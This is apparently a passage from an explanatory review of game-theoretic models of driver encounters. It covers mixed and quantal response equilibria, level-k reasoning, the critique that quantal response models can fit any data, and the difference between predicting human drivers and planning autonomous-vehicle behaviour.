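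Siebinga and colleagues call this a miscommunication. Human drivers in their experiment sometimes switched plans in the same way, but ended up with a collision or a smaller change of speed rather than a standstill. An equilibrium in open-loop trajectories rules out such switching, because each driver's plan is already a best response to the other's and neither has a reason to change it halfway.

The psychological approach may still need some game theory. In 2023, Gustav Markkula and colleagues built a model that combines noisy perception, beliefs about the other person's intentions, gradual accumulation of evidence and behavioural game theory. It reproduced several features of encounters between drivers and pedestrians that simpler versions of the model missed.

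### Raising one driver's stakes

These accounts can make the same predictions about an ordinary encounter, so a test has to change the encounter, for example by putting one driver in a hurry. In the crossing game, if A is in a hurry, A's cost rises from 3 to 6 when only A yields and from 4 to 7 when both yield. B's costs don't change.

| | B goes | B yields |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A goes** | 100, 100 | 0, 3 |
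| **A yields** | 6, 0 | 7, 4 |

In the mixed equilibrium, as at the earlier hurried crossing, A's chance of going stays at 4/101 because it depends only on B's costs, although common sense suggests that A will now go more often. A's hurry makes B go more often instead. B's chance q now has to satisfy 100q = 7 − q, so it rises from 4/101 to 7/101, or about 7 per cent.

Models of limited reasoning predict a different result once they allow for errors. Level-k drivers who never err behave as before. A level-1 driver in A's position compares a loss of 50 for going with a loss of 6.5 for yielding and still yields, and a level-2 driver still goes. But a driver who errs less when errors lead to larger losses will go more often as the loss from yielding grows. The table gives the chances of going, in per cent, before and after the change. λ is the drivers' precision, and the level-0 driver goes half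 the time.

| Model | A before | A after | B before | B after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed equilibrium | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 6.9 |
| Level 1 with errors, λ = 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Level 2 with errors, λ = 0.1 | 58 | 65 | 58 | 57 |
| Quantal response equilibrium, λ = 0.05 | 25 | 44 | 25 | 12 |
| Quantal response equilibrium nearest the mixed one, λ = 1 | 6.6 | 6.2 | 6.6 | 9.6 |

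The last two rows show that, in quantal response equilibrium, A's hurry can make A go more often or less often. When drivers are imprecise, there is a single solution, and A goes more often. When drivers are precise, there are several solutions. In the one that resembles the mixed equilibrium, A goes slightly less often, because B's extra boldness outweighs A's hurry. In the solutions where one car nearly always goes first, A goes more often.

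The two pure equilibria are the same as before, so they don't by themselves predict a change in how often A goes first. But if drivers settle on the equilibrium with the lowest total delay, A will now always go first, because the total is 3 seconds when A goes first and 6 when B does. Previously it was 3 seconds either way. An increase in how often A goes first would therefore be evidence against the mixed equilibrium, but not against equilibrium in general.

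The risk model has no cost of delay that an experimenter could raise. In that model, a hurried driver A would presumably aim for a higher speed or tolerate more risk before changing plan, and either would make A go more often. B would respond only to how A's car moves. An experimenter could therefore run a second comparison, telling B about A's hurry before the encounter in only half of the trials. In the mixed equilibrium, B's behaviour changes only if B knows A's costs, whereas in the risk model, telling B makes no difference unless A also drives differently.

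None of the driving studies described so far included this experiment, but laboratory researchers have run a similar one. Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, collected data on games that people played only once. For each game, they found one version in which behaviour fitted Nash equilibrium well, then changed the payoffs and found that behaviour differed greatly from the equilibrium prediction.

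One of Goeree and Holt's games is a version of matching pennies. One player, Row, earns 80 cents if the two players' choices match and 40 if they don't. The other, Column, earns 40 if they match and 80 if they don't. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random with equal chances, and the players did roughly that. Goeree and Holt then raised Row's payoff for matching on one option, and in another version lowered it. In equilibrium, Row should still choose that option half the time.

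| Row's payoff for matching on the option | Row chose it | Row's equilibrium share | Column chose it | Column's equilibrium share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 48% | 50% | 48% | 50% |
| 320 | 96% | 50% | 16% | 12.5% |
| 44 | 8% | 50% | 80% | 91% |

Row players nearly always went for the larger prize and avoided the smaller one almost as consistently. Column players' choices were much closer to equilibrium, but they may simply have guessed that Row would chase the 320 cents, so they stayed away from it.

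In matching pennies, the equilibrium and this guess shift Column's play in the same direction, but at the crossing they shift B's in opposite directions. If B guesses that a hurried A will go, B should yield more often, whereas in the mixed equilibrium B goes more often. If drivers reason as people seem to have done in the laboratory, A will go more often and B less often.

Matching pennies is a limited comparison for driving because it has no pure equilibrium, so the players had no convention to fall back on, while drivers usually do. In the merging simulator, head starts largely decided who went first, so an experimenter would have to start the two cars level to see any effect of the stakes.

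### Models that can fit anything

If A does go more often, a determined modeller could make almost any of these theories fit that result. This is the most serious methodological objection to game models of driving, and economists have developed it most carefully for quantal response equilibrium.

In the general form of quantal response equilibrium, each player adds a random error to the payoff of every action and picks the action with the highest total. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that if the modeller may choose the distribution of the errors, the model can reproduce any behaviour in any single game, as long as every action has some chance of being chosen. This holds even if the errors must average zero and be independent across actions.

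Their construction is easy to apply at the crossing. Recordings might show drivers on both sides going 90 per cent of the time and therefore colliding in 81 per cent of encounters. These drivers would seem irrational, since going has an expected cost of 90 and yielding costs 3.1. But their behaviour is exactly a quantal response equilibrium if each driver misjudges the cost of going by −90 with probability 0.9 and by +810 with probability 0.1, an error that averages zero. Nine times out of ten, going then seems to cost nothing and the driver goes. Otherwise it seems to cost 900 and the driver yields.

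Researchers rarely allow such strange errors. They normally use the logit formula, which has one adjustable number, λ. It rules out the 90 per cent, because drivers can't choose a much worse action more often than a better one. But it rules out little at an ordinary crossing. If the two drivers are alike, a suitable λ can reproduce any rate of going between 4 per cent (perfect precision) and 50 per cent (pure chance). Haile and colleagues likewise warn that the logit version may rule out little in symmetric games with two actions.

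Road data add a further problem, because nobody knows a driver's costs. In a laboratory, the experimenter pays the participants and so knows their payoffs. Haile and colleagues point out that if known payoffs put no restriction on behaviour, then we can learn nothing about unknown payoffs from behaviour in a single game.

Haile and colleagues say their result "implies no critique" of quantal response equilibrium as an idea. The result means that a good fit is informative only to the extent that the additional assumptions could have produced a bad one. Other researchers have responded by looking for assumptions that are weak enough to be believable but that data could still contradict.

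*Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) restricts how players respond but leaves their errors unspecified. Its two main conditions are that a player must choose an action with a higher expected payoff more often than one with a lower expected payoff, and must choose an action more often if its expected payoff rises while the payoffs of other actions stay the same. The drivers who go 90 per cent of the time violate the first condition.

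Haile and colleagues prefer to compare games in which the payoffs change but the errors keep the same distribution. In the case of the hurried driver, raising A's costs makes going 3 seconds more attractive to A, while each percentage point added to B's rate of going makes it about 1 second less attractive. So if A's errors keep the same distribution, whatever its shape, A must go at least as often as before when B's rate rises by less than about 3 points, and no more often than before when it rises by more. In the last row of the table above, B's rate rises by just over this limit, so A goes slightly less often.

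B, whose costs never changed, provides an even simpler check. If B's errors don't depend on A's stakes, the rates at which the two drivers go must move in opposite directions, so no quantal response equilibrium of this kind could explain both drivers going more often after A's costs rise.

Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2019), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, turned the same idea into a general statistical test. If the hypothesis holds, choices across a set of related games must on the whole shift towards the actions whose payoffs improved. In laboratory data on games like matching pennies, they rejected the hypothesis for all players pooled together, but for more than half of the players individually they could not reject it. This is what one would expect if people differ in how they err, and a model with a single λ for all drivers would have the same problem.

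The assumption that errors are fixed is not always a good one. Haile and colleagues note that researchers usually estimate the errors afresh for each version of a game, and that a formal test on auctions rejected a single error distribution. People may concentrate harder when more is at stake. A driving model with a different λ for every distance from the conflict point also lets errors vary, and loses the same amount of testability.

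Quantal response is not the only account that can be adjusted to fit behaviour after the fact. A modeller can always explain a driver who waits for no apparent reason by adding a penalty for seeming rude. A level-k modeller can change the level-0 rule, and a risk-based model has thresholds for every driver. Even the Nash, independent and cooperative versions of Khakpour and colleagues' model were nearly indistinguishable until they were used to predict other drivers. All four accounts therefore need to be tested by fixing their adjustable numbers in one situation and then predicting what happens in a different one.

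### Predicting drivers and choosing how to drive

Planners based on Nash equilibrium predict what people will do and decide what the car should do in a single calculation. This is convenient, but it can make the difference between the two tasks easy to miss.

Rahmani and colleagues describe the same overlap in machine learning. Methods that model one vehicle at a time are used both to train the AV's own driving and to create the simulated human drivers around it. But a simulated human should make mistakes as often as people do, while an AV should not. Suppose that human drivers go in 10 per cent of encounters at the crossing, whichever side they come from. An AV that copied them would be an excellent model of a human driver but would drive poorly, colliding with them in 1 per cent of encounters and having an average cost of 4.5 seconds. An AV that always yielded would never collide and would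 have an average cost of 3.9 seconds.

Better prediction doesn't always lead to better driving either. Suppose the probability that B will go is 5 per cent, and one model estimates it at 1 per cent and another at 15. The first estimate is closer, but it makes the AV go, since 1 per cent is below the threshold of 4/101. The true expected cost of going is 5 seconds, against 3.95 for yielding. The second estimate is further off, but it makes the AV yield, which is the right decision. Measures such as average position error treat mistakes in both directions alike, but for a planner, wrongly expecting a car to yield is far worse than wrongly expecting it to go.

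A descriptive model may also not determine what a car should do. *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (2020) warns that such models "may be incomplete as active controllers", because they can allow several Nash equilibria without selecting one. A model that allows either car to go first at a crossing is consistent with whichever one does, but a car's software has to choose whether to go or wait.

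The gap game's unique equilibrium may well describe human drivers accurately, but it doesn't follow that AVs should play it. Two AVs with the same software can both keep the gap, because their maker can bind both of them in advance. Against a human who is sure to close the gap, an AV that keeps it helps the human and leaves its own passengers worse off. Whether the AV should do that depends on how much its maker owes to passengers and how much to other road users, which can't be determined from data on human driving.

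Conversely, equilibrium can be a sensible rule for how cars should behave even if it is a doubtful description of how people drive. People may never compute an equilibrium, but no car can gain by abandoning an equilibrium plan alone. Engle and colleagues value this property for robots that carry out a plan over several seconds. Their planner selects an equilibrium using an overall cost function, and choosing that function is also a decision about how cars ought to behave.

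Sarkar and Czarnecki divide the building of a planner into separate steps. An engineer selects a model of the other road users, estimates its parameters, and then generates a safe manoeuvre that takes the model into account. Their study covers mainly the first two steps. Because the steps are separate, the engineer can use a level-k or risk-based model for the humans and a quite different method for the car, such as a planner that guards against the worst plausible reaction.

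Predicting one car and reproducing the variety of real traffic can require different driver models. Khakpour and colleagues found that the average weights of similar drivers usually gave the best prediction of a particular car's behaviour, at least for speed and acceleration. But when every simulated car used such averages, the spread of mean speeds was only 81 per cent of the recorded spread. Giving each car one real driver's complete set of weights raised it to 92 per cent. An AV that has to anticipate the car in front could use the average. A company testing whether its AV copes with unusual drivers would need the varied population, because average drivers are the least likely to cause trouble.

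The tasks can't be separated completely, since people respond to what the AV does. Siebinga and colleagues argue that an AV that claims the right of way against human drivers' customs will be unacceptable to its passengers and to others, and that drivers read intentions from gaps and changes of speed. So a planner has to predict how people will interpret the AV's movements as well as where they would otherwise go. Recordings of human traffic aren't enough for this, because people may treat a car differently if they know it is automated. Experiments with a physical AV, such as the one on pedestrians and the Sequential Chicken model, are therefore more useful for planning than their small scale suggests.
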